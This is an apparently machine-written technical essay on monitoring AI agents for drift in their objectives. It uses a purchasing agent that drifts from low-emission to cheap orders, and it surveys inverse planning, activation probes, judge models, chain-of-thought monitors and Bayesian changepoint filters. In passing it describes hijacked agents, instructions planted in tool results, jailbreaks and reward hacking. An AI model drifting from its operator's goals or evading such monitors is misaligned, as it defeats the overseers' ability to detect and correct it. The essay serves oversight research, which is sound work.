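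After a while, a few particles usually hold most of the weight. SIPS then resamples, copying heavy particles and discarding light ones. Resampling can remove a goal that later turns out to be right, so SIPS also has a rejuvenation step. For some particles, it proposes a new goal that looks close to the agent's current position. For others, it proposes a new plan starting around when the old one stopped matching the agent's behaviour. A Metropolis–Hastings acceptance test keeps these changes consistent with the posterior.

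Because the model includes short-sighted plans, it can account for mistakes without ruling out the correct goal. In one test maze, the agent wants a blue gem behind two locked doors. It uses its only key on the first door, not realising that it should have collected two other keys, and gets stuck. SIPS can infer the goal from such a run because some of its particles represent an agent that wants the blue gem but stopped planning too early, whereas methods that assume every goal is achievable cannot.

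The purchasing agent could fail in a similar way. It might spend several steps opening an account with a low-emission supplier, discover that the supplier does not deliver to the factory, and buy the cheap offer because the deadline is near. A monitor that uses only the order record would record only a cheap purchase. An inverse planner would also take into account the earlier steps, which make sense only if the agent was trying to cut emissions.

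Tan and colleagues tested SIPS on four kinds of problem. The table shows how often SIPS ranked the true goal first after a quarter and after three quarters of the agent's actions. The comparison method, a form of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, had access to the agent's whole path in advance, which no live monitor could have.

| Problem | Possible goals | SIPS, after a quarter | SIPS, after three quarters | Comparison, after three quarters | SIPS start-up time | SIPS time per step |
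|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 53% | 67% | 86% | 13 s | 1.8 s |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 74% | 80% | 3.3 s | 0.7 s |
| Block Words | 5 | 78% | 91% | 96% | 21 s | 2.5 s |
| Intrusion detection | 20 | 65% | 87% | 100% | 375 s | 6.6 s |

SIPS did better than this comparison method after a quarter of the actions on every problem except intrusion detection, but worse on all four after three quarters. Without advance access to the path, the comparison method took between 11 minutes and five hours to start on the three larger problems, and did no better than chance on two of them. But it beat SIPS on the taxi problem by the end, scoring 92%, because that problem has only 125 states.

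These figures are somewhat favourable to SIPS because the imperfect agents in the test used the same planning model and settings that SIPS assumed. When the researchers changed the agents' settings or planning method, accuracy after three quarters of the actions ranged from 43% to 90%. For five human players, it was 79% in the maze and 73% in Block Words.

SIPS also needs a finite list of goals and a formal description of the environment, with every action's preconditions and effects. An operator could write such a description for an ordering system with a few well-defined functions, but not a complete one for an agent with a web browser. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) offers a partial solution. A language model translates a written account of a situation into code, the system discards translations that fail to run, and an inverse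 planner infers the goal from the rest. In 18 short scenarios about a player looking for a trophy on an obstacle course, the combined system predicted people's judgements better than a language model alone. An operator could try the same translation on an agent's text logs. But agreement with human judgements in these scenarios is little evidence of accuracy on real logs, and a mistranslated action would enter the calculation as fact.

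### Goals that nobody listed

A drifted agent may be pursuing an objective that is not on the monitor's list. The purchasing agent could come to favour one supplier, whatever its prices or emissions. If the list contains only "low emissions" and "low cost", the posterior will concentrate on whichever of the two fits the agent's actions better, even if neither fits well.

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Tan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) extends SIPS to such cases. After each action, a fast procedure proposes new goals from surface cues, and inverse planning then checks each proposal against all the agent's actions so far. In the paper's task, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell an unknown English word. If it puts *i* on top of *n* and *k*, the procedure proposes "pink". If it then puts *t* on top of *p*, "pink" loses weight, because an agent spelling that word would have no reason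 to cover the *p*.

The algorithm weights each newly proposed goal by the joint probability of that goal and the observed actions, divided by the probability that the cue would propose the goal. The division keeps goals from gaining an advantage merely because they are proposed more often. The algorithm then reweights the old hypotheses by the latest action, resamples down to a fixed number N, and merges duplicates.

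The blocks could spell between 145 and 807 words, depending on the scenario. Checking every word took 7.3 seconds per action on a laptop and gave the true word an average probability of 0.15. The open-ended method took 0.08 seconds with two particles and 0.95 seconds with 50, and averaged 0.17 to 0.18. The cues alone took at most three milliseconds and averaged about 0.15, but did much worse in scenarios designed so that the obvious completion made no sense given the agent's earlier moves. The averages are low partly because they include the early steps, when hundreds of words are still possible.

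The probability assigned to the true word had a standard deviation between runs of the algorithm of 0.22 with two particles and 0.05 with 50. A monitor that acts on a single run should therefore use 50 particles, which still takes under a second.

The main weakness is that the method gives a goal no probability until the cues propose it. When the word was "chump", most human participants and the two-particle version proposed "jump" and "hump" and found the answer only at the last step. The exhaustive method gave "chump" a noticeable probability earlier. This matters for value monitoring because an unusual objective may be the one the operator most wants to find. For the purchasing agent, a run of orders to one supplier could be a cue for "favours this supplier", and the planner would then check whether low emissions explain the same orders. The operator would also benefit from keeping a few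 rare but serious goals permanently on the list, so that detecting them does not depend on a cue.

### Inferring weights instead of choosing a goal

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or outcome, from an agent's behaviour. Several reward functions usually explain the same behaviour, so a single best estimate can be misleading. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore compute a probability distribution over reward functions. The likelihood of a series of actions is

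P(actions | R) ∝ exp(α Σ_i Q*(s_i, a_i, R)),

where Q* is the value of each action if the agent acts optimally afterwards, and α plays the same part as β. Multiplying this by a prior over R gives the posterior. The prior can express a belief that most states have little reward, or that a few goal states have a great deal.

For the purchasing agent, this replaces a choice between two goals with a distribution over the difference in value between the two offers. The values 2.2 and −0.4 become points on a continuous scale, and the partly drifted agent, which makes cheap picks 25% of the time, lies between them at 1.1. The trial with five cheap picks in 50 orders gives a 95% range of roughly 1.3 to 3.2 for this difference. If the range for a later period were well below that, it would suggest that the agent now gives more weight to cost, even if it is far from caring only about cost.

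The inference takes a lot of computation because every candidate reward function has its own optimal behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir use a sampling procedure, PolicyWalk, that moves through the space of reward functions in small steps. It keeps the current optimal policy (the rule that gives the best action in each state) and recomputes it only when a step has made some other action better. They prove that, under a uniform prior and suitably scaled rewards, the number of sampling steps needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states. In simulated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of an earlier method that returned a single answer.

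The model assumes that the agent's policy stays the same throughout the observations. If the purchasing agent's weights changed halfway through the data, the method would estimate a blend of the old and new weights. An operator can limit this problem by analysing short periods separately, but the estimated ranges will be wider.

### The Alignment Auditor

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) apply the Bayesian approach to language models. They compare a baseline model with an "expert" version that was trained further to be less toxic. Both complete the same prompts, and the researchers try to infer the reward that explains the difference between the completions. Each completion counts as a single action with no later consequences, so the method avoids the hard planning problem.

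The reward of a completion o is θ·φ(o), where φ(o) is a vector of numbers from inside the language model that represents the text, and θ is a vector of weights. For a pair consisting of an expert completion o⁺ and a baseline completion o⁻, the likelihood is

P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α θ·(φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)))),

which is the softmax rule for two options. The researchers start from a normal prior centred on zero and approximate the posterior over θ with independent normal distributions, one for each weight. They split the data into five rounds, and the posterior from each round becomes the prior for the next.

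A second stage checks how far to trust the result by dividing the uncertainty about a completion into ambiguity in the text itself and uncertainty about θ, which more data could reduce. In an optional third stage, the researchers train the baseline model on the inferred reward and compare the result with the same model trained on the true reward. If the inferred reward has captured the objective, the two models should behave alike.

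A toxicity classifier supplied the reward in these experiments, so the true reward was known. The models were small, from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, and wrote completions of only about 20 tokens. The inferred reward ranked the expert's completion above the baseline's in 75% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77% for Llama-3.1-8B. When used to detect toxic text, it had an AUROC of 0.83 and 0.92, respectively. On a second task, where the objective was helpfulness, the pairwise accuracy was about 73% for both models and the AUROC was 0.70.

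An earlier study by members of the same group, *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024), shows why they wanted a distribution. They fitted single reward functions to models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The best reward function classified toxic text with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. But eight different reward functions performed well for the smaller model, and some mainly punished toxic text while others mainly rewarded harmless text.

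Bou and colleagues present the narrowing of the posterior over five rounds as evidence that the audit reduces such ambiguity. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, with a normal prior and this likelihood, each properly fitted round narrows the distribution whatever the data contain, even if they contradict the previous round. The posterior was far narrower after five rounds than after one, but pairwise accuracy was 75.2% after five and 76.0% after one. The AUROC for single texts did rise from 0.80 to 0.83. An operator using the method to look for drift would need to compare the estimated weights from different periods, because a change of objective would shift the weights without widening the distribution.

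The uncertainty measure was more useful as a warning of unusual input. The researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, and the variance of the inferred reward identified the resulting completions with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 for a toxicity score. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a text's distance from the training data. Much of that correlation is built in, because the variance of a linear reward is a weighted measure of how far the text's features are from their average. An operator can therefore treat high variance as a sign that the text is unlike the audit's data, in which case the inferred reward may be unreliable.

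The training check provides the strongest support for the method. Toxicity fell about as much in models trained on the reward from rounds two to five as in a model trained on the true reward. The first-round reward came from the same procedure but failed badly, because the model trained on it avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". A reward can therefore rank existing completions fairly well and still describe the objective poorly, and this might not have been clear from the ranking scores alone.

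To audit the purchasing agent in this way, the operator could give the same orders to the current agent, with its full context, and to the version from the trial period. If the features are emissions and total cost, the operator can interpret the inferred weights directly, which is not possible with the internal features that Bou and colleagues used. The audit would show only how the current agent differs from the trial version.

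### What can run during the work

Once the operator has fixed the values and β, updating the belief takes only a few multiplications per action, so a monitor can do it even when it must approve each order before the agent places it. Scoring a new output with an Alignment Auditor reward is also fast if the operator can read the text's features from the agent's model or a separate one, because the score is a weighted sum of those features.

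Searching for plans takes longer, at 0.08 to 0.95 seconds per action for the open-ended method and 0.7 to 6.6 seconds for the original SIPS. At these speeds, a monitor could keep up with an agent that places an order every few minutes. It would struggle to approve each of a coding agent's rapid tool calls in advance, but it could follow a few steps behind, or run only when the simple calculation gives a suspicious result. These times come from small formal environments, so an operator would have to measure them again on the agent's own task.

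Fitting β, estimating a full posterior over rewards and retraining a model to check the result all take a lot of computation, so they belong in periodic audits rather than live monitoring. Each round in the Alignment Auditor takes 3,000 optimisation steps, and the training check requires a full reinforcement learning run. An operator might fit β and the reward weights before deployment and after every authorised change of goal or model, then update the live monitor with the results.

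## Reading values from text, judges and internal activations

Choices are the most direct evidence of an agent's objective, but they accumulate slowly. The purchasing agent also leaves a log of tool calls and may write out its reasoning before each order. If the operator runs the model, a monitor can also read its activations, the numbers the model computes to produce each word. These signals differ in the resources they require, how early they are available and what their detectors learned to predict. None of the studies below trained a detector to predict a change in values.

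### Tool-use statistics

Statistics on tool calls are the easiest signal to compute, since they need only a log and some arithmetic. Rath defines three: a chi-squared test that compares how often the agent calls each tool in successive periods, an edit distance that counts the changes needed to turn one sequence of calls into another, and a divergence measure that shows how far the distribution of a tool's parameters has shifted. All three need enough calls in both periods, so they detect changes late.

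A purchasing agent that has switched to minimising cost may still call the same tools in the same order. The first two statistics would miss the change unless the agent had also stopped opening the emissions database. The third would detect it if the supplier's name is one of the parameters, but the name gives the same information as the record of the agent's picks.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained detectors to recognise sessions in which planted text had taken over the agent. One detector combined the number of calls to each tool with ten general features, such as the length of the session and of the tools' outputs. It had an AUROC of 0.879 on synthetic sessions from the AgentDrift benchmark, scoring each session after it ended. But no detector trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on another benchmark,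 AgentDojo. One design had an AUROC of 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo, so it had probably learned features peculiar to that benchmark, such as its fixed attack strings. Even within AgentDrift, the detectors that had ranked highest fell behind the others when fewer than about half the calls went to familiar tools. An operator who gives the agent new tools should therefore expect to retrain a detector of this kind.

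### Written reasoning and judge models

Written reasoning can reveal a motive before the agent acts. The purchasing agent might write that the low-emission offer costs 8% more and that it will therefore take the other one. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and monitorable if a reader can tell from it that the model is taking a dangerous action. Reasoning is most plausibly monitorable when the model has to work out the action in text. Picking the cheaper of two offers takes almost no working out, so a purchasing agent whose values have drifted might never write a sentence that reveals its motive.

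When the reasoning is informative, losing it is costly. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. Monitors that saw only the models' actions did much worse than monitors that saw the reasoning. In several examples, the final answer left out how a cue in the prompt had influenced it, although the reasoning still mentioned the link. (Developers may not be able to keep such reasoning readable in future models.)

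Reading an agent's reasoning at scale usually requires a judge, a second language model that evaluates the first. AlignmentCheck, a judge that Abbasi and colleagues tested, receives the user's request and the agent's actions so far. It checks whether the latest action serves a goal that the user did not set, which is close to what a value monitor has to check. It had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo without training on that benchmark.

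*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes two related designs. Task Shield checks whether each instruction and tool call contributes to the user's goals. MELON hides the user's request and flags an attack if the agent still makes the same tool calls, because something other than the request must be causing them. All these designs compare behaviour with the current request. A judge given only the factory's request for 500 brackets will approve the cheap order, so the operator must also give it the standing instruction about emissions and the agent's earlier orders.

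Using a comparably capable model to judge every interaction could double the cost of running the system, according to Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. A judge must also wait for a completed response, as *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) points out, whereas an activation monitor can give a reading while the model is still writing. The delay matters less for an agent whose orders go through only after approval.

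Comparing text with example sentences takes less computation. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes an open-source system that measures how similar each prompt is to descriptions of good and bad working habits. It had an AUROC of 0.83 against a judge model's labels on real coding sessions and took 1.8 seconds per prompt on an ordinary processor. Rewriting the descriptions from general maxims into concrete first-person sentences raised the AUROC on a synthetic test from 0.51 to 0.79. However, the system scores only what the user types, not the agent's output, so it cannot detect a change in the agent's values.

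### Probes on Gemini

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds little computation. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found that capturing one layer's activations in a 7-billion-parameter model did not measurably delay a single request and slowed a batch of eight by 0.067%. These figures exclude the probe's own calculation. The main restriction is access. *DriftNet* (2026) notes that probes need the model's internals, which customers of a closed model do not have.

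Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest design is a linear probe that averages over the prompt:

score = (1/n) Σ_j w·x_j,

where x_j is the activation vector at token j, n is the number of tokens and w is a vector of learned weights. An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one, in which the weights depend on the activations. The researchers' MultiMax probe takes a maximum instead:

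score = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j),

where y_j is the activation vector after a small neural network has transformed it, and each learned vector v_h picks out one pattern.

The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, with a harmful request placed before, after or among large amounts of code. They also tested the probes on conversations in which the malicious purpose emerged over several turns. The table compares the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself acting as a judge.

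| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 3.3% |
| Rolling-means attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
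| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

Averaging fails on long prompts because it dilutes the signal. A harmful request of 100 tokens makes up only one ten-thousandth of a million-token average. Taking the maximum solves this but gives every harmless token a chance to trigger a false alarm. One MultiMax probe with 20 learned patterns flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The rolling-means probe compromises by taking an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and using the highest one. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, to search about 2,500 designs, and it found variants of MultiMax on its own.

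The multi-turn problem remains largely unsolved. Even with multi-turn conversations in the training data, the better probes missed more than a fifth of the attacks. The judge missed fewer but flagged more harmless conversations, so Kramár and colleagues recommend a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to the judge. The cascade's overall error was lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash's alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

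Gradual drift is probably more like a multi-turn attack than a request hidden in code, because no single passage contains it. The Gemini probes are also applied only to what the user sends, so their error rates measure how well they detect malicious requests, which is a different task from detecting a change in an agent's priorities.

### Predicting failure from the first rounds

Probes can give a reading very early in an agent's run. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained them to predict whether an agent would eventually fail its task. Three small models each made 800 attempts in a text-based crafting game, TextCraft, and 800 in a simulated shop, WebShop. After each round, a logistic regression predicted failure from the activations at the last token of the agent's action.

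In TextCraft, the probe for Qwen-2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.86 after the first round. A comparison monitor that used only outward signs, such as the length of the agent's replies and the number of error messages, was barely better than chance at that point and became informative around the third or fourth round. Some probes needed more rounds. For Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, the AUROC rose from 0.59 after one round to 0.90 after three, and for Llama-3.2-3B the probe was close to chance for the first two rounds.

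Ruan and colleagues used the scores to stop attempts that seemed likely to fail. In the best case, this saved 60% of the generated tokens when the target was to keep 90% of the attempts that would have succeeded. With a stricter target of 95%, using the probe saved 42% of the tokens for Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, while using the outward signs saved 10%.

The probe was trained on labels for task failure, not for a change of objective, and it may be detecting hard tasks more than the agent's state, although the researchers did test it on tasks outside its training data. To build a probe that detects drift early, an operator would need runs labelled by objective, for example from copies of the agent that a misleading transcript had caused to drift.

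### The Assistant Axis

One probe-like method comes closer to measuring an agent's character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) searched three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) for a direction in activation space that separates a chat model's default persona, the helpful assistant, from other characters.

The researchers wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and asked the same 240 questions under each prompt. That gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model picked out the answers in which the model fully played its part, and the researchers averaged the middle-layer activations over those answers to get a vector for each role. They did the same for the model's default persona. The axis is then

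v = (mean activation in the default persona) − (mean of the role vectors).

Projecting the activations of any later reply onto v measures how close the model is to its default persona. The direction also affects behaviour. When Lu and colleagues kept the activations of Qwen and Llama from falling below a set minimum along v, harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, and scores on tests of ability did not drop.

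To see when models move along the axis, the researchers had other language models play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. All three models stayed near the default persona when helping with code or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI.

This movement does not necessarily accumulate. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. A low reading may therefore reflect an unusual message more than a lasting change in the model.

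The axis is also only a moderate guide to harm. In one test, Qwen and the other models took on a role in the first turn and received a harmful request in the second. The first reply's position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful responses at 0.39 to 0.52, accounting for 15% to 27% of the variation. Models near the default end very rarely gave harmful responses. Further away, harmfulness depended on the role. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the default persona, but the demon was more harmful.

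The axis therefore measures distance from one persona and gives little information about which values have replaced it. A cost-minimising purchasing agent can still behave like a competent assistant, and ordering parts is the kind of bounded task that kept the models near their default. The agent's cheap picks could rise from 10% to 60% with no visible movement along the axis. Lu and colleagues leave the link to preferences and values for future work. An operator could try their method with copies of the agent told to minimise cost and copies told to minimise emissions. The resulting direction would separate the two instructions, but nobody has shown that an agent drifting without an instruction would move along it. The three models Lu and colleagues tested were also much less capable than the leading models and did not use written reasoning.

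### Whether activations add information

It is tempting to think of activations as a view into what a model really wants. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deception by tool-using agents, cites work that warns against treating a probe score as direct access to a model's beliefs. Gao gives a more general argument. Let O be everything the model has received and written so far, and let A be its activations. A fixed model computes A from O, so A = f(O). Any alarm rule h that uses the activations is then also a rule that uses the text, namely h(f(O)). In the notation of information theory,

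I(Y; A | O) = 0,

where Y is whatever the monitor wants to predict. Somebody who knows O learns nothing more about Y from A.

This ceiling applies to an ideal reader with unlimited computing power. A real judge may miss information in the text, while a probe can use computation the model has already done. Gao's text-based monitor predicted whether a model would refuse a request with an AUROC of 0.899, compared with 0.934 for the activation probe and 0.935 for the two combined. On AgentDojo, the AUROCs were 0.786, 0.803 and 0.799, respectively. The gain on refusals makes the probe useful, but it does not show that the activations contained information absent from the text.

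In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested how much monitors gain from reading the activations that produced the behaviour. Their monitors predicted whether a user's hint or a planted instruction had changed the model's answer. Some read activations from the original run, while others read activations from the same model as it processed a paraphrase of the transcript, the same text in a different format, or the same text under another system prompt. Monitors that read the original activations did best in every setting, but their AUROC was at most 0.014 above that of the strongest alternative. The advantage was larger in cases where a paraphrase changed the model's behaviour.

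Gao's argument requires the observer to have the whole input, and many observers do not. AlignmentCheck receives the agent's tool calls but not the tools' results, so instructions planted in those results never reach it. A provider may also hide the system prompt or the written reasoning. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) shows that the advantage of adding activations to the best possible monitor of written reasoning depends on how much relevant information they hold beyond the text. If the operator's log contains only offers and picks, a probe might react to a supplier's web page that told the agent to put cost first. Storing the page in the log would give a text monitor the same information.

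### Converting a score into a likelihood ratio

The monitor can't put a probe score of 2 or a judge's "yes" into Bayes' rule directly. The operator first needs two sets of held-out cases, meaning cases that played no part in training the detector, one from drifted agents and one from undrifted agents. After fitting a distribution to the scores in each set, the operator divides one by the other:

LR(s) = p(s | drifted) / p(s | undrifted).

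If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a mean of 0 for undrifted agents and 1 for drifted ones, the likelihood ratio for a score s is exp(s − 0.5). A score of 2 has a ratio of 4.5, a score of 0.5 is neutral, and a score of −1 has a ratio of 0.22. This detector has an AUROC of 0.76, so one score is about as informative as one of the agent's picks.

If the scores do not follow a simple curve, the operator can count the cases in each band of scores. When 20 of 100 drifted cases and 5 of 200 undrifted ones fall in the same band, the ratio is 0.20/0.025 = 8. But with only five undrifted cases in the band, the true ratio could easily be anywhere from about 3.5 to 25. This uncertainty is worst at extreme scores, where the ratio is largest and there are the fewest cases, so it is sensible to cap the ratio at a value the data can support.

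When a judge gives a yes-or-no verdict and flags a case, the likelihood ratio is its true-positive rate divided by its false-positive rate. If it passes the case, the ratio is its miss rate divided by the share of undrifted cases it passes. Abbasi and colleagues calculate that if 2% of sessions were hijacked, 9.6% of the flags from AlignmentCheck running on an open model would be correct. This implies a likelihood ratio of about 5.2 for each flag, slightly less than the 6 for a single cheap pick, although the flag is evidence of hijacking and the pick is evidence of drift.

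Some classifiers return a probability, which partly reflects the share of drifted cases in the training data. If half of the training cases had drifted, a well-calibrated output of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 and a likelihood ratio of 4. If only a fifth had drifted, the starting odds were 1 to 4, so the same output means a likelihood ratio of 16. If drift affects only one agent in a hundred in live work, an operator who treats the 80% as the probability of drift will greatly overestimate the risk.

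If drift becomes more or less common, the operator only has to update the prior, as long as the score distributions for drifted and undrifted agents don't change. New tools, longer contexts or an updated model can change them, and a high AUROC on the old data would not reveal this. The drifted cases used to estimate the likelihood ratio will also usually come from a laboratory, so the ratio may be wrong for drift that looks different.

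### Correlated evidence

A monitor with several signals can easily count the same evidence more than once. Suppose it takes five readings, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, and multiplies the ratios as if the readings were independent. The combined ratio is 3⁵ = 243, which raises the probability from a prior of 1% to 71%. If the five readings are near-copies of one observation, the correct ratio is close to 3 and the probability rises only to about 3%.

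Readings taken during an agent's run often nearly duplicate each other. A judge run on five consecutive steps gets mostly the same context each time. Five replies to similar messages would have similar projections on the Assistant Axis, since the latest message largely determines the position. The same sentence may also affect both a probe and a judge.

For scores that follow normal distributions with equal spread, there is a simple correction. If n readings have a correlation of ρ with one another among agents of the same status (drifted or undrifted), the correct combined ratio is

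LR = (LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LR_n)^(1/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

Five independent readings, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, combine to a ratio of 243. If the readings have a correlation of 0.9, the combined ratio falls to 3.3, and even a correlation of 0.5 reduces it to 6.2. The correlation has to be estimated from agents already known to have drifted or not, because drift itself makes the signals rise together.

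For different kinds of signal, the exact rule is

LR(a, b) = LR(a) × LR(b | a),

where LR(b | a) compares how probable b is in drifted and undrifted cases that have the same value of a. If b merely repeats a, this second ratio is 1. Estimating it directly takes a lot of data, so a more practical method is to train one classifier on all the signals together and convert its single score into a ratio. Ruan and colleagues tried such a combination and found that adding the outward signs to the activation probe saved no further tokens. For their task, a monitor that multiplied the two signals' separate ratios would have been counting much of the same evidence twice.

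## Updating the belief when the objective can change

The monitor gets a likelihood ratio from each order, probe score or verdict and must combine it with the evidence from earlier steps. The calculations so far have multiplied all the ratios since the first order, which assumes that the agent has had one objective throughout. But an agent's objective can change, even after a hundred orders.

### Why a fixed-goal posterior fails

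Suppose the purchasing agent makes 100 low-emission picks in a row. Each one multiplies the odds of drift by 4/9, while a cheap pick multiplies them by 6. If the agent then drifts, it takes about 45 cheap picks in a row to bring the probability of drift back to its initial 1%.

A more typical history does not help much. If the first 100 orders include ten cheap picks and the agent then switches to minimising cost, the probability takes about 73 more orders, on average, to return to 1%, and another six to reach 50%. Without the history, six orders would have been enough to reach 50%.

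The monitor's arithmetic is correct, but it only compares "the agent has been drifted since the first order" with "the agent has never drifted". The 100 low-emission picks are overwhelming evidence against the first hypothesis, and neither hypothesis allows for drift that begins at order 101. The rule that flags four cheap picks in a batch of ten avoids this problem by ignoring earlier orders, but this discards evidence that would help detect slow drift.

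### The two-state filter

A hidden Markov model lets the agent's state change between orders. In the simplest version, the agent is either undrifted or drifted, and an undrifted agent drifts with probability h, the hazard rate, before each new order. The monitor starts with p, the probability after the last order that the agent has drifted, and updates it in three steps.

1. Predict. Allow for the chance that drift has just begun: p⁻ = p + h(1 − p).
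2. Weigh. Multiply p⁻ by the probability that a drifted agent would make the observed pick, and 1 − p⁻ by the probability that an undrifted agent would.
3. Normalise. Divide both products by their sum, so that the two probabilities add up to 1.

In terms of odds, the whole update is

new odds = likelihood ratio × (old odds + h) / (1 − h).

With h = 0, this reduces to the fixed-goal posterior. With h = 1%, the predicted probability never falls below 1%, however long the agent has behaved well, which limits how much old evidence can offset new evidence.

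During a run of low-emission picks, the belief in drift settles at about 0.8%. The prediction step raises it to 1.8% and the next low-emission pick brings it back. If the agent then makes three cheap picks in a row, the belief rises to 10%, 42% and 82%. (After 100 low-emission picks and three cheap ones, the fixed-goal posterior would still be around 10⁻³⁵.)

An agent that hasn't drifted still picks the cheap option on one order in ten, so the estimated probability of drift will often jump to 10%. Five low-emission picks bring it back to about 1%.

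These figures assume that a drifted agent never goes back to its old goal. That suits an operator who wants to know whether drift has ever happened, but it makes the filter slow to detect a recovery. After 20 cheap picks in a row, about 40 low-emission picks would be needed to bring the belief below 50%. If the model also gives a drifted agent a 1% chance of recovering at each step, five low-emission picks are enough. When an operator restarts an agent with a clean context, resetting the belief makes more sense than waiting for it to fall.

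The filter can have more states, such as one for an agent that makes cheap picks on 25% of orders, and the likelihood ratio can come from any signal. The monitor still has to combine correlated signals into one ratio first, because the prediction step doesn't stop it from counting the same evidence twice.

### How the hazard rate affects delay and false alarms

The table shows the filter's behaviour at four hazard rates, using the same pick rates of 10% and 60%. For illustration, the monitor raises an alarm when the belief passes 50%, and the belief returns to its settled level after each false alarm. The count of drifted orders includes the one that triggers the alarm.

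| Hazard rate | Settled belief | After one, two and three cheap picks | Average number of drifted orders before an alarm | Average number of orders between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 1%, 7%, 30% | about 8 | about 2,000 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 10%, 42%, 82% | 5.4 | about 210 |
| 5% | 4% | 37%, 80%, 96% | 3.4 | about 46 |
| 10% | 9% | 57%, 90%, 98% | 1.7 | 10 |

Raising the hazard rate from 0.1% to 1% lets the monitor detect a change about three orders sooner but makes false alarms roughly ten times as frequent. At 10%, every cheap pick triggers an alarm, so the monitor provides no more information than a list of cheap picks.

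Changing the alarm level has almost the same effect as changing the hazard rate. A filter with a hazard rate of 0.1% and an alarm at 50% behaves much like one with a hazard rate of 1% and an alarm at 91%. An operator who sets the alarm level by testing the monitor on runs without drift can therefore make up for a poor guess at the hazard rate.

The guessed hazard rate matters much more if somebody reads the belief as a probability. If drift actually begins once in 10,000 orders, three cheap picks in a row justify a belief of about 4%, but a filter set to a hazard rate of 1% gives 82%. An operator without a measured hazard rate should treat the output as a score rather than a probability.

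The hazard rate can vary from order to order. Suppose the operator assumes 1% for most orders but 10% for the first order after the agent's context is compacted. A single cheap pick on that order raises the belief to 42%, compared with 10% if the hazard rate had stayed at 1%.

### When the new objective is unknown

The two-state filter requires a model of how a drifted agent behaves. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) gives a method that estimates that behavior from the data. It keeps a probability for every possible value of the run length r, the number of observations since the last change.

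When a new observation x arrives, each run length r gives it a predictive probability π(r), calculated only from the observations in that run. The run then either continues or ends:

P(run grows to r + 1) ∝ P(r) × π(r) × (1 − H)

P(run length returns to 0) ∝ Σ_r P(r) × π(r) × H,

where H is the hazard rate. Dividing by the total gives the new distribution. H can depend on r, but it is constant if the gaps between changes follow a geometric distribution, and it then equals one divided by the average gap. A hazard rate of 1% means one change every 100 orders on average.

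For the purchasing agent, suppose that every rate of cheap picks between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start of a run. After k cheap picks in r orders, the probability that the next pick is cheap is (k + 1)/(r + 2). This is 11.5% for a run of 50 orders with five cheap picks, and 50% for a new run. If the agent now makes three cheap picks, the probabilities for the second and third are 67% and 75% if a new run has begun, but only 13% and 15% if the old run has continued. Together, the three picks multiply the odds in favour of a new run by about 111. The two-state filter, with its rates fixed in advance, would have multiplied them by 216.

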